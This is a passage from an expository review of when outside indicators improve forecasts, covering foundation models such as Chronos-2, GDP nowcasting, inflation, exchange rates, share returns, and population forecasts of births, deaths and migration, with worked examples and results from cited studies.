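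As the title suggests, their models mostly estimate the current month before the official figure comes out. Searches can't lead travel by more than the time between looking up a trip and taking it, which is often a few weeks. Search data can therefore help a hotel plan next month's staffing but hardly help an airline plan next year's routes. The relation between searches and travel may also drift as people move, for instance, from search engines to travel apps.

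### Foundation models and series that run ahead

Giving a foundation model several indicators at once doesn't avoid the selection problem, because the model still has to detect that one series runs ahead of another. Chronos-2 failed to do this on random noise in the *Foundations without Fundamentals* test mentioned earlier. The covariate was an exact copy of the target that ran 48 steps ahead, and the model had to forecast the next 48 steps, so the covariate's history already contained every answer. The result was much the same for random walks, in which each value equals the last one plus a random step. There, the copy lowered Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the last value. Moirai and Toto had the same weakness.

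The same study then compared Chronos-2 and DLinear on real data. DLinear is a linear model with 840 parameters that trains in minutes. The first task was to forecast the Delaware River's flow at one gauge using readings from another about 100 miles away, which run roughly 14 hours ahead. The second was deliberately artificial, with Nvidia's future share price supplied as the leading series. The table gives the MASE.

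| Task | DLinear without → with the leading series | Chronos-2 without → with the leading series |
|---|---|---|
| River flow, 14 hours ahead | 8.82 → 6.69 | 7.16 → 6.74 |
| Nvidia share price, 16 steps ahead | 11.29 → 4.29 | 10.56 → 9.90 |

Adding the second gauge improved Chronos-2's river forecasts by only 5.9%, compared with 24.2% for DLinear. Chronos-2 was still nearly as accurate as DLinear because it had started from a lower error. The leading series for the share price contained much more information, so ignoring it reduced Chronos-2's accuracy far more.

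Further training can partly correct the problem. Chronos-2's errors fell by 17% to 24% after fine-tuning on noise and random walks paired with copies that ran ahead of them, so its design does allow it to use a leading series. Fine-tuning on the full range of test series brought little improvement.

A simpler remedy is to shift the indicator forward by its lead before passing it to the model. In the tile example, the permits for January to April would become known values for July to October. Chronos-2's forecasts were almost perfect when it received the copy as a known-future covariate, lined up with the target. *Foundations without Fundamentals* did not test this with economic indicators, and a forecaster would still have to find the right indicator and its lead from the same few dozen months of sales.

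## Outside indicators in forecasts of the economy and financial markets

New car registrations affect a tyre supplier's sales, but the supplier is too small to affect registrations. In a whole economy, hardly any series is outside in this sense. For example, when prices rise quickly, the central bank raises interest rates, which lowers spending and output, and weaker output slows the rise in prices. Even a forecast can change the outcome. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) gives the example of a central bank that forecasts house prices and raises interest rates in response, so that prices end up lower than forecast.

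In economic forecasting, a series is called a covariate because of its role in the forecast, even if the target also affects it. For example, a forecaster of inflation can use past unemployment as a past-only covariate although each affects the other, or can treat both as targets in a vector autoregression. Central banks also make conditional forecasts, which assume a future path for a few series, such as the oil price. These series resemble known-future covariates, but their values are assumed rather than known. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) cites a recommendation by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, that staff should highlight the forecast errors that surprises in these series do not explain. Comparing ex ante and ex post forecasts similarly separates errors due to the covariates' predicted values from other errors.

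### Estimating the current quarter

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, is usually reported quarterly, weeks after the quarter ends. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy* (2026) defines nowcasting as estimating such a figure for the current or just-completed period before its official release. Coincident indicators add little to a forecast of next month's sales, but they are valuable in nowcasting because many come out before GDP.

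Quarterly growth compares average output in three months with average output in the three months before. It therefore depends on monthly growth in five months. For the third quarter, it is approximately

g = (g_May + 2g_June + 3g_July + 2g_August + g_September) / 3

A third of the total weight falls on May and June, before the third quarter begins, and another third falls on July, so a forecaster with good indicators up to July already has much of the information needed for that quarter. *Designing a Nowcasting Model for GDP Growth* (van Rooijen, van Dijk and de Winter, 2025) uses the same pattern of weights to link monthly series to Dutch GDP.

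A bridge equation is the simplest way to combine monthly and quarterly data. It relates GDP growth to the quarterly average of a monthly indicator, and a second model forecasts the months that are still missing. Suppose GDP growth in percent is 0.1 + 0.3x, where x is the percentage growth in average industrial production from the previous quarter. Production averaged 100 in the second quarter and was 101 in July, and the second model forecasts that it will stay at 101. Then x is 1 and the nowcast is 0.4%. If the August figure is 99.5 and the model forecasts the same for September, the quarterly average is 100 and the nowcast falls to 0.1%. If the August figure is 101, the nowcast stays at 0.4%, because a new figure changes it only if it differs from the forecast.

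Mixed data sampling (MIDAS) regression skips the second model and uses the monthly values directly:

y = α + β(w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) + e

Here x₀ is the latest monthly value, x₁ the value from the month before, and so on. The weights w add up to 1 and follow a curve with only one or two parameters, so the regression can include a year of monthly values without estimating twelve separate coefficients. For example, if three months are used and each weight is 0.6 times the previous one, the weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.18, starting with the latest month.

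With dozens of indicators, central banks often use a dynamic factor model, as the New York Fed does for its published nowcast. In its simplest form, the model is

xᵢₜ = λᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ

fₜ = afₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Each indicator xᵢ responds with its own strength λᵢ to a common factor f, which is roughly the state of the economy. The rest, eᵢ, is noise specific to that indicator. Combining indicators reduces this noise. If 100 indicators each equal the factor plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.2. The model also works with a "ragged edge", where some series end in August and others in June, because it estimates the factor from whatever figures are available.

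### First releases and revisions

Economic figures are revised after publication, so a realistic test needs each figure as it stood on the forecast date. Many studies reproduce only the publication delays. Van Rooijen and colleagues removed figures that would not yet have been published, but used revised data downloaded in January 2024 for the rest. They argue that factor models are robust to revisions, because revisions to different series may cancel out.

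Revisions to data can change a nowcast noticeably. Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz (2025) report in *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world* that the European Central Bank's nowcast of growth in the third quarter of 2025 rose on 16 September, mainly because of revisions to past industrial production. Some revisions are predictable. Winkelried, Cruz and Torres (2026), in *Nowcasting GDP using data revisions in an emerging economy*, found systematic patterns in the revisions to Peru's monthly GDP and used them to correct the early figures.

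### Tests at two central banks

van Rooijen and colleagues, who work at the Dutch central bank, estimated GDP growth for 41 quarters from 2013 to 2023. The table compares their factor model with an autoregression, which uses only past GDP growth. It gives the autoregression's root mean squared error divided by the factor model's, so a value above 1 means that the factor model was more accurate.

| When the estimate was made | 2013–2019 | 2013–2023 without the first three quarters of 2020 | All of 2013–2023 |
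|---|---|---|---|
| First month of the previous quarter | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Last month of the previous quarter | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| First month of the quarter itself | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| Last month of the quarter itself | 1.06 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Second month after the quarter | 1.11 | 1.27 | 1.20 |

The indicators gave no advantage before the quarter began. They helped once monthly data for the quarter started to arrive, but in the years before the pandemic the advantage was small and not statistically significant. The later figures probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because van Rooijen and colleagues chose their final model from 360 versions by its errors over the same years.

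Nowcasting models with 24 monthly series were as accurate as models with 129. The kind of indicator mattered more than the number, since adding business and consumer surveys clearly lowered the error. Surveys come out around the end of the month they describe, while production figures take weeks longer.

Excluding the three pandemic quarters, the average forecast of private-sector economists had an error 49% higher than the factor model's in the second month after the quarter. With those quarters included, its error was 32% lower than the model's. The economists knew about the lockdowns and could adjust their forecasts at once, but the monthly series showed little of the scale of the collapse at first, partly because the researchers had trimmed extreme values from them.

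The ECB's tests were more realistic, using first-release data where available, but they covered only 14 quarters, from early 2022 to mid-2025. Eraslan and colleagues compared the bank's old bridge equations with a new set that includes more data on services and allows for changing volatility. The new models had a lower mean absolute error in this period, but the old ones had been more accurate before the pandemic. The bank redesigned its models with the post-pandemic years in mind and then tested them on those years, so the new models' advantage may not last. ECB staff projections, which include judgement, were more accurate overall than the new models.

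Eraslan and colleagues also report that the link between surveys and economic activity had become weaker and less stable in recent years, so forecasters can't assume that the best indicators of the past decade will remain the best. This finding does not contradict the Dutch result, since most of the Dutch test period came before the energy crisis.

### Forecasts a year or more ahead

At longer horizons, no monthly data for the target period exist yet, so an indicator has to lead the economy by many months. Stock and Watson (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, tested whether a few factors extracted from 215 monthly US series could provide such early signals. They forecast eight measures of output, income, employment and prices 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, from 1970 to 1998.

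Stock and Watson's first forecasts had only about 130 months of history, too few to fit an ordinary regression on 215 covariates. They instead calculated principal components, which are weighted averages of all the series. The first component captures as much of the series' shared movement as one average can, and the second captures as much as possible of what remains. They then regressed the future value of the target on a few of these components and the target's own past values. These forecasts were more accurate than autoregressions, small vector autoregressions and models based on traditional leading indicators.

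D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2006), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, used 131 monthly series and found that forecasts of US inflation and output had lost much of their lead over naive forecasts since the mid-1980s. Forecasts by professional forecasters and the Federal Reserve's staff also lost much of their lead. The economy had become much steadier by then, so there was less movement for any indicator to predict.

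### Unemployment as a predictor of inflation

The Phillips curve is the best-known relation between two economic series. It says that inflation tends to fall when unemployment is high and to rise when it is low. In a simple version for forecasting, the change in inflation over the next year is

πₜ₊₁₂ − πₜ = β(uₜ − u*) + e

where π is inflation over the past 12 months, u is the unemployment rate and u* is the rate at which inflation stays constant. If β is −0.5 and unemployment is two points above u*, the equation predicts that inflation will fall by one percentage point.

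Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, compared Phillips curve forecasts with the simple rule that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. They tested a textbook equation, more elaborate models based on Stock and Watson's work, and the Federal Reserve's own forecasts. Over the preceding 15 years, none was more accurate than the simple rule, or better than a coin toss at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

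This failure points mainly to the first condition for a useful covariate, that it must add information to the target's own past. Unemployment was known on the forecast date, so errors in predicting it did not cause the failure. Monetary policy may explain why it added so little. If a central bank reacts to unemployment and keeps inflation near its target, only surprises move inflation, and past unemployment can't predict those. Similarly, outdoor temperature is a poor predictor of the temperature in a house with a good thermostat. McLeay and Tenreyro (2020), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, show that such a policy can make a Phillips curve hard to find in the data even when it holds exactly.

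In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts* (2008), Stock and Watson found that Phillips curve forecasts tended to beat a good univariate model when unemployment was more than about 1.5 percentage points from its normal level. When unemployment was closer to normal, they were no better or worse.

Machine learning with many covariates has produced more encouraging results. *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2021) used more than 100 monthly series to forecast US inflation from 1990 to 2015. Random forests were the most accurate method, with a mean squared error up to 30% lower than that of the univariate benchmarks, equivalent to a root mean squared error about 16% lower. Medeiros and colleagues attribute this to both the way random forests select variables and their ability to fit nonlinear relationships. It is unclear how much of the gain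 came from the covariates, because the benchmarks also used different methods.

### Exchange rates with the future already known

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, gave economic models an unusual advantage. They forecast the dollar's value against the mark, the yen and the pound up to 12 months ahead. A simplified version of the models is

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m*) + a₂(y − y*) + a₃(r − r*) + e

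where s is the logarithm of the exchange rate, m is the money supply, y is income and r is the interest rate. The asterisks mark the foreign values. For the forecast period, Meese and Rogoff entered the actual later values of these covariates. The models still failed to beat a random walk, which predicts that the exchange rate will stay where it is.

Ashley's criterion can't explain this failure, because the models received actual values instead of forecasts. More likely, one of the other two conditions wasn't met, either because the history was too short to estimate the coefficients well or because the relation changed. Floating exchange rates were less than a decade old, so both are plausible. Cheung, Chinn and Garcia Pascual (2005) repeated the exercise with newer models and longer data series in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Nineties*. No model beat the random walk consistently,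 and those that did well for one currency and period often did badly for another, which suggests that the relations were unstable.

Makridakis and colleagues report that the models with economic covariates in the tourism forecasting competition were more accurate with predicted covariate values than with actual ones. The actual values should have lowered the error if the relation between income, prices and travel had stayed the same, which suggests that the relation changed.

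A forecaster without knowledge of the future faces a further difficulty, because traders have already acted on the published data. Engel and West (2005), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, assume that the exchange rate reflects the economic conditions that traders expect in all future periods, with each period counting b times as much as the one before. If f stands for these conditions and their changes follow Δfₜ = φΔfₜ₋₁ + εₜ, the exchange rate changes by

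Δsₜ = [φ(1 − b) / (1 − bφ)] Δfₜ₋₁ + εₜ / (1 − bφ)

Past data can predict only the first term. With φ = 0.5 and b = 0.97, its coefficient is 0.03, while the coefficient on the new surprise ε is 1.94. Past data then explain 25% of the variation in economic conditions but only about 0.03% of the variation in the exchange rate. Economic conditions can therefore be almost useless for forecasting the exchange rate even when they determine it completely.

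### Predictors of share returns

Investors have an even stronger reason to trade on an indicator until it no longer predicts returns. If published data showed that shares would rise by 5% next month, buyers would push the price up today. Researchers have nevertheless proposed many predictors of the equity premium, the return on shares above that on safe government bills. They include interest rates, inflation and the ratio of dividends to share prices.

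In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Welch and Goyal (2008) tested the main candidate predictors against a benchmark forecast, the average premium up to the forecast date. Most of the predictors had performed poorly for 30 years, and the estimated relations were unstable. An investor with only the information available at the time could not have used them to profit by moving in and out of the market.

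In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) extended the test to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables from 26 later papers. More than a third of the new variables were no longer statistically significant even in the full history used to estimate them. Half of the rest forecast poorly, and only a few still did reasonably well.

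Even a real predictor is hard to use when returns are so noisy. Suppose an indicator explains 0.5% of the variance of monthly returns. The break-even rule of Castle and colleagues implies that including it lowers forecast error only after about 200 months of data, or nearly 17 years. Reaching an average t-statistic of 2 would take about 66 years of data, and the relation would have to stay the same throughout.

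In *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson (2008) replied to the pessimistic results. They ruled out estimates that made no economic sense, such as forecasts of a negative premium, and many predictors then beat the historical average by a small margin. They calculated that small margins can matter to investors, because the proportional gain in expected return is roughly the share of variance explained divided by the square of the Sharpe ratio (the average premium divided by its standard deviation). With a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.1, explaining 0.5% of the variance raises the expected excess return by about half, although it lowers the typical forecast error by only 0.25%. An investor gets this gain only by taking larger positions when the forecast is favourable, and only if the relation lasts.

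### Why recessions decide many comparisons

*New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality* (Siliverstovs, 2021) compares the New York Fed's earlier nowcasting model with a forecast that always predicts average past growth. The table gives the difference in their mean squared errors, which is negative when the nowcasting model was more accurate.

| Quarters included | 20 weeks before the GDP release | 10 weeks before | Week of the release |
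|---|---|---|---|
| 65 quarters of expansion, 2002–2019 | +72% | +28% | −2% |
| Plus 7 quarters of the financial crisis | +17% | −31% | −55% |
| Plus the first 2 quarters of 2020 | −5% | −82% | −69% |

In 65 of the 74 quarters, a constant did better than the model or about as well. The other nine quarters produced nearly all of the model's overall advantage, and at 20 weeks the second quarter of 2020 alone reversed the ranking.

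The formula for the value of a known covariate helps explain this. The gain, β²σx², is small when indicators stay close to normal and large when they fall steeply. During an expansion, it may be smaller than the error added by estimating the relation. Share returns show a similar pattern. Henkel, Martin and Nardari (2011), in *Time-Varying Short-Horizon Predictability*, studied seven large economies and found that common predictors such as the dividend yield predicted returns in recessions but hardly at all in expansions. A likely reason is that investors demand a higher reward for holding shares in bad times.

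A forecaster can't simply use the indicators only during recessions, because officials often don't date a recession until after it has begun. Whether to use them depends on which errors matter most to the forecaster. A central bank may accept a slightly worse nowcast in most quarters to get a much better one in a crisis, while a firm that needs a routine growth figure for its budget may do better with the average.

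### A foundation model and German consumer prices

Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on 110 components of Germany's consumer price index, forecasting 3 and 12 months ahead from one starting point a year between 2021 and 2025. The model was about as accurate as exponential smoothing and ARIMA when it forecast each component from its own past. Its error fell when it forecast related components together, such as all those for food and non-alcoholic drinks, and it then beat both statistical methods on most components.

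However, the additional series were other targets, not covariates. The gain suggests that the past prices of one food help forecast the price of another, but the test included no outside indicators such as energy costs, wages or interest rates.

Ansari and colleagues report that the advantage over the best statistical method is highly significant (p < 0.001). That figure probably overstates the certainty, because there were only five starting points and the 110 prices rose together in the inflation surge of 2022, so they are far from 110 independent tests. The surge may also have favoured joint forecasting, since a rise in some prices was then an unusually good sign that others would follow. Adding wholesale gas prices, in the version available on each forecast date, would test whether an outside indicator lowers the error further.

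## Outside drivers in forecasts of births, deaths, migration and population

Population forecasts often run to the end of the century, far beyond the range of any useful economic forecast. National statistics offices usually make them without economic inputs, which works because much of the future population is already alive.

### Information in the age structure

The standard technique, the cohort-component method, moves each age group forward one year at a time:

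N(x + 1, t + 1) = N(x, t) × s(x, t) + M(x, t)

Here N(x, t) is the number of people aged x in year t, s is the share who survive the year, and M is arrivals minus departures. Births come from multiplying the number of women at each age by the birth rate at that age.

Suppose a country has 120,000 people aged 30, up from 110,000 ten years ago, but only 100,000 people aged 20. If 99.2% of the 20-year-olds survive the next decade and net migration adds 5,000, there will be 104,200 people aged 30 in ten years. A univariate forecast that extends the past trend in 30-year-olds gives 130,000, because that trend doesn't reflect the fall in births two decades ago.

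The number of 20-year-olds is internal information about the population, not an outside covariate, even though it resembles a leading indicator of the number of 30-year-olds ten years later. Both numbers count the same people, so the link between them is arithmetic, needs no estimation and can't weaken.

The economy can change the result only through births, deaths and migration. In the example, births no longer affect the result. Doubling deaths would lower it by 800, while zero net migration would lower it by 5,000, so income or unemployment data could improve this forecast mainly by helping to predict migration. The birth rate matters much more over 50 years, because everyone under 50 at the end of that period will be either a migrant or someone who has not been born yet today.

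The same arithmetic makes population by age a good covariate for other series. Most children who will start school in four years are already born, so a forecaster of school places has a covariate whose future values are nearly known.

### Yearly deaths, income and smoking

Lee and Carter (1992), in *Modeling and Forecasting U.S. Mortality*, introduced what became the standard model of death rates:

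log mₓₜ = aₓ + bₓkₜ + eₓₜ

Here mₓₜ is the death rate at age x in year t. *Gaussian Process Models for Mortality Rates and Improvement Factors* (2016) describes aₓ as the age shape, kₜ as the year trend and bₓ as the age-specific pattern of change. The last term is the remainder. Forecasters usually extend the trend as a random walk with a steady drift d:

kₜ = kₜ₋₁ + d + uₜ

Suppose k is 0 today and falls by 1 a year, and b is 0.02 at age 70 and 0.005 at age 90. Over ten years, the death rate falls from 2% to 1.64% at age 70 and from 18% to 17.1% at age 90.

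As with tourist arrivals, the trend already includes most of the effect of slowly rising incomes, so income has little left to add.

Most of the evidence on income concerns association, not forecast accuracy. In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), Samuel Preston found that people live longer in richer countries, but that rising income explained only about 10% to 25% of the worldwide gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. In *Trends in Mortality Decrease and Economic Growth* (2014), Niu and Melenberg added gross domestic product to the Lee-Carter model, and it fit past death rates better.

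The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, forecasts deaths with an index of income, education and fertility. *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* (Vollset, Goren and colleagues, 2020) cites an out-of-sample test in which IHME's mortality model beat the most widely used demographic model. The IHME model also includes risk factors for particular diseases, so the result can't be credited to income.

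The case for smoking is much stronger. Li and Raftery (2019), in *Accounting for Smoking in Forecasting Mortality and Life Expectancy*, separate deaths due to smoking from the rest:

non-smoking death rate = (1 − y) × death rate

Here y is the share of deaths at a given age caused by smoking, estimated from lung cancer deaths. The method forecasts y and non-smoking life expectancy separately, then recombines them. For example, if the death rate is 1% and y is 20%, the non-smoking rate is 0.8%. If the non-smoking rate later falls to 0.7% and y falls to 10%, the overall rate becomes 0.7%/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.78%.

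Smoking is easier to forecast than most covariates because a generation that smoked heavily carries the risk into old age, so its deaths at 50 help predict its deaths at 70. Among men in most of the countries studied, the share of deaths due to smoking has already peaked.

Li and Raftery tested their model's accuracy by fitting it to data up to 2000 and forecasting life expectancy in 67 countries for 2000 to 2015. The model also had to forecast smoking deaths. The table gives the mean absolute error in years.

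| Method | Men | Women | Men's outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee-Carter | 2.04 | 1.21 | 20% |
| Lee-Miller, a version matched to observed life expectancy | 1.54 | 0.75 | 42% |
| United Nations type of model, without smoking | 1.27 | 0.88 | 95% |
| Li and Raftery's model, with smoking | 0.96 | 0.72 | 90% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both models describe gains in life expectancy with the same kind of curve. The model with smoking had 24% lower error for men and 18% lower error for women, but the models also differ in other ways, so this is not a strict ablation. For women, the smoking model was only slightly more accurate than Lee-Miller, which has no covariates.

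The Lee-Carter intervals were far too narrow. One reason is that the method treats only the year trend as uncertain, as *Gaussian Process Models for Mortality Rates and Improvement Factors* also points out.

Accounting for smoking can raise or lower long-range forecasts of life expectancy. For 2055 to 2060, Li and Raftery forecast a life expectancy of 86.1 years for American men, 2.1 years higher than the forecast from the model without smoking. For Chilean men, whose smoking deaths had not clearly begun to fall, including smoking lowers the forecast by 1.8 years.

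Most other drivers are less predictable. Most demographic forecasts leave out covariates partly because they are hard to forecast, according to *Estimating and Forecasting the Smoking-Attributable Mortality Fraction for Both Genders Jointly* (2019).

### Weekly deaths, temperature and influenza

The heatwave of August 2003 killed about 15,000 people in France. Those deaths were less than 3% of the year's total, but they raised the number of deaths in the first 20 days of August by about 60%. Weather therefore matters far more in a weekly forecast of deaths than in a yearly one.

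Robben and Barigou (2025), in *A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting*, extended the Lee-Carter model to weekly deaths at ages 50 and over in 12 French regions. Leaving out the region, their equation for week w of year t is

log mₓₜw = aₓ + bₓkₜ + cₓλw + dₓf(temperature) + gₓh(influenza)

The term λw is the normal seasonal pattern, and cₓ, dₓ and gₓ let each effect vary with age. The function f is curved, so both heat and cold can raise mortality. Both f and h also use data from earlier weeks, up to three weeks back for temperature and seven for influenza.

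The estimated effects are associations, and they differ widely between places. At ages 90 to 94, a week at the 99.5th percentile of local temperatures was associated with 59% higher mortality in the Paris region and 2% higher in Brittany, including the effect over the following weeks. In several regions, deaths fell below normal after a hot week, probably because some people who died in the heat would have died soon anyway. Part of the effect therefore cancels out in yearly totals.

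To test accuracy, Robben and Barigou fitted the model to data from 1990–2014 and forecast 2015–2019. They ran it once with observed temperatures and influenza levels, and once with values simulated from seasonal time series models. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends absolute error to forecasts of the whole range of outcomes, and lower scores are better.

| Covariates | Root mean squared error, actual values | CRPS, actual values | CRPS, simulated values |
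|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.78 | 4.21 | 4.21 |
| Temperature | 8.64 | 4.15 | 4.19 |
| Influenza | 8.73 | 4.19 | 4.24 |
| Both | 8.25 | 4.02 | 4.12 |

In ex post tests, which used the covariates' actual values, the two together lowered the root mean squared error by 6%. The reduction was 8% at ages 90 to 94, but there was none at 50 to 54. With simulated values, the improvement in CRPS shrank from 4.5% to 2.1%, and influenza alone made the forecast slightly worse.

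A simulation that starts in 2014 can't predict a particular heatwave in 2018. The remaining 2% more likely comes from a more realistic range of outcomes and a better estimate of the normal season, which past epidemics no longer distort. A hospital planning for next week has weather forecasts and recent influenza reports, so its gain should be closer to the ex post figure.

Yearly and weekly deaths need different covariates, even though a dataset may label both "demographic". Smoking histories help forecast mortality over decades but change far too slowly to help forecast next week's deaths, and next week's temperature is almost useless for forecasting life expectancy in 2050.

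### Births from past fertility or from its drivers

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she experienced the current birth rate at every age. The United Nations forecasts it from past fertility alone. Its model describes how fertility falls from high levels, then lets countries that have completed this decline drift towards a long-run level:

fₜ₊₁ = μ + ρ(fₜ − μ) + eₜ₊₁

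If the long-run level μ is 1.6, ρ is 0.9 and fertility is now 1.2, the expected next value is 1.24. Under this equation, forecast fertility rises in any country below its long-run level.

IHME instead predicts how many children each generation of women will have had by age 50. Vollset and colleagues use the equation

C = β₀ + β₁ × met need + g(education) + η

C is the average number of children, and met need is the share who have modern contraception among women who want to avoid pregnancy. The function g is a curve, and η is the remainder, which follows a random walk. Both covariates are measured when the generation is 25. C is steadier than the total fertility rate, which dips temporarily when women postpone births. In countries with low fertility, the total fertility rate rose in 29.4% of country-years, while C rose in 13.9%.

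The resulting projections of world population in 2100 differ by about 2.1 billion, with 8.79 billion from Vollset and colleagues at IHME and 10.88 billion from the United Nations at the time. They attribute a third of the gap to faster fertility decline in sub-Saharan Africa and two thirds to lower fertility in countries already below 2.1 births per woman, the level that keeps a population stable without migration. Even an extra 0.1 births per woman in the low-fertility countries would mean 528 million more people in 2100. The 95% intervals overlap widely, at 6.8 to 11.8 billion for IHME and 9.4 to 12.7 billion for the United Nations.

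Both organisations have since lowered their fertility forecasts. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) compares the latest versions. The United Nations now expects about 1.8 births per woman and 10.2 billion people in 2100. IHME's 2024 forecast, in *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, adds child mortality and population density as covariates and gives 1.59 births per woman. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the probability that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The United Nations thus moved towards IHME's view because of new fertility data, without using any covariates.

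The main objection to the United Nations method is that it projects a recovery in low fertility. Its developers first estimated the recovery part of the model from 21 countries where fertility had risen again, 19 of them European. By 2006, according to Ciganda and colleagues, 55 countries and territories had seen fertility fall under 1.5 births per woman. Forty of these later recovered by 0.2 or more from their low point, but 32 of the 40 have since dropped back below 1.5.

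IHME's method requires forecasts of education and contraception, and it assumes that fertility will keep responding to them as it has in the past. Critics of its earlier projections also questioned the starting data and the treatment of low-fertility countries. Education is more predictable than income, since most women have finished their schooling by 25. But it can't explain much of the difference between countries where nearly all women already have long schooling and access to contraception.

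IHME's evidence on accuracy is limited. Education and contraception together account for 80.5% of the variance in C, but this is an association in past data. Two series that both trend for decades can fit each other closely. Vollset and colleagues also report lower out-of-sample errors than the United Nations models. The accuracy test in IHME's 2024 abstract uses a weaker benchmark, which holds birth rates at 2007 values through 2021 even though fertility was falling in much of the world then.

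Ciganda and colleagues tested how well past fertility alone predicts future fertility. They trained a small neural network on the fertility histories of 230 countries and territories, without covariates, and forecast 15 years ahead from 1995, 2000 and 2006. Across 144 populations, the network's median percentage error was 8.4%, compared with 9.0% for the United Nations model and 12.6% for a simple trend. The difference from the United Nations model was not statistically significant overall, but the network was clearly more accurate where fertility started below 1.5. A simple regression on the same histories did as well as the network.

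The study did not run IHME's model on the same test, so it can't show whether including education would have reduced the error further. The best place to test this may be countries with more than 2.1 births per woman, where schooling and contraception still vary most. All three leading models underestimated fertility there, by about 0.1 births per woman on average.

### Forecasts and conditional projections

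A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, so later data can prove it wrong. A conditional projection is an estimate of what would follow if certain assumptions held. IHME's figure of 8.79 billion people in 2100 is a forecast because it uses the most likely paths of education and contraception. Vollset and colleagues also projected 6.29 billion for a world that meets the United Nations targets of universal secondary education and universal access to contraception by 2030. They note that many countries are not on track to meet these targets, so comparing the 6.29 billion with the actual population in 2100 will not test the projection.

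The conditional projection, like a retail pricing decision, requires an estimate of a causal effect, in this case the effect of education on fertility. The association between the two could exaggerate that effect, because some girls leave school when they become pregnant, and families who want fewer children may also keep their daughters in school longer.

*Does Female Schooling Reduce Fertility?* (2008) provides separate evidence that schooling has a causal effect on births. Osili and Long used Nigeria's introduction of free primary education in 1976, which expanded schooling more in some regions than in others, to estimate that an extra year of school lowered births before age 25 by 0.26 per woman. Some of these women may have had the children later, so the effect on completed family size could be smaller. The study did not test whether schooling data make forecasts more accurate.

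Even if the effect is causal, its importance varies greatly by country. Across IHME's scenarios, Nigeria's fertility rate in 2100 ranges from 1.57 to 3.11, but China's only from 1.41 to 1.47, so the choice of education path greatly affects population projections for Nigeria but has little effect on those for China.

### Migration

Migration can multiply within months when a war starts or a border opens, so past trends are a weaker guide than they are for births and deaths. The best-known outside predictors come from gravity models, named after Newton's law:

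flow from i to j = G × Pᵢᵃ × Pⱼᵇ / Dᵢⱼᶜ

P is population, D is distance, and the other letters are constants to estimate. Many versions add income, language or past colonial ties.

These variables can explain why many more people move from Mexico to the United States than from Mongolia to Portugal. They are much less useful for predicting change, because distance is fixed and populations grow slowly. If a and b are both 1 and each population grows by 1% a year, the predicted flow rises by about 2%, while real flows can double. Beyer, Schewe and Lotze-Campen (2022) found in *Gravity models do not explain, and cannot predict, international migration dynamics* that the models captured differences between pairs of countries but largely failed to capture changes over time. A model can therefore explain a high share of the variance across countries and still forecast poorly.

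An earlier back-test had a similar result. *Bayesian Probabilistic Projection of International Migration Rates* (2013) compares three methods on held-out data for all countries. A model that used only each country's past migration rates, with some information shared between countries, was more accurate than both a gravity model and a forecast that repeated the latest rate.

Economic covariates have not clearly improved migration forecasts for a single country either. In *Assessing time series models for forecasting international migration* (2019), Bijak, Disney and colleagues compared several methods, some with economic covariates, on past flows to and from the United Kingdom. Migration was hard to predict, and no method was best for all flows. Bijak and colleagues recommend choosing a method for each flow separately and planning for large errors.

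Web searches may give early warning of migration, as they do of travel. *Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility* (2022) reviews this work and finds search data useful only as one input to a larger model. In one Russian study, search volume did not rise with migration between regions, yet adding search data improved the forecasts. Preliminary findings for Germany suggest that arrivals have a clear seasonal pattern that searches lack. *An LSTM approach to Forecast Migration using Google Trends* (2020) reports lower errors for a neural network with search data than for a gravity model, but because the type of model also changed, the comparison does not show how much the search data contributed.

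Forecasts of asylum applications need a much shorter horizon. *Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale* (2020) forecasts applications in the European Union up to four weeks ahead. Its inputs include events in the countries of origin, irregular border crossings and searches on 17 topics, such as passports and the right of asylum. The system discards topics that don't help for a particular country. Its accuracy tests cover all these inputs together, so they don't show how much searches alone help. Border crossings may well matter more than searches, because someone who has just crossed is likely to apply soon.

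A change in the law can affect migration more than any economic covariate. Before ten countries joined the European Union in 2004, *The Impact of EU Enlargement on Migration Flows* (Dustmann and colleagues, 2003) used income differences and past migration to estimate that net migration from those countries to Britain would be 5,000 to 13,000 people a year. The estimate assumed that Germany would also open its labour market. Germany kept its restrictions while Britain opened its market, and net arrivals were several times higher than estimated. The estimate was in effect a conditional projection, but many people read it as a forecast.

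## How far a domain label can guide the choice of covariates

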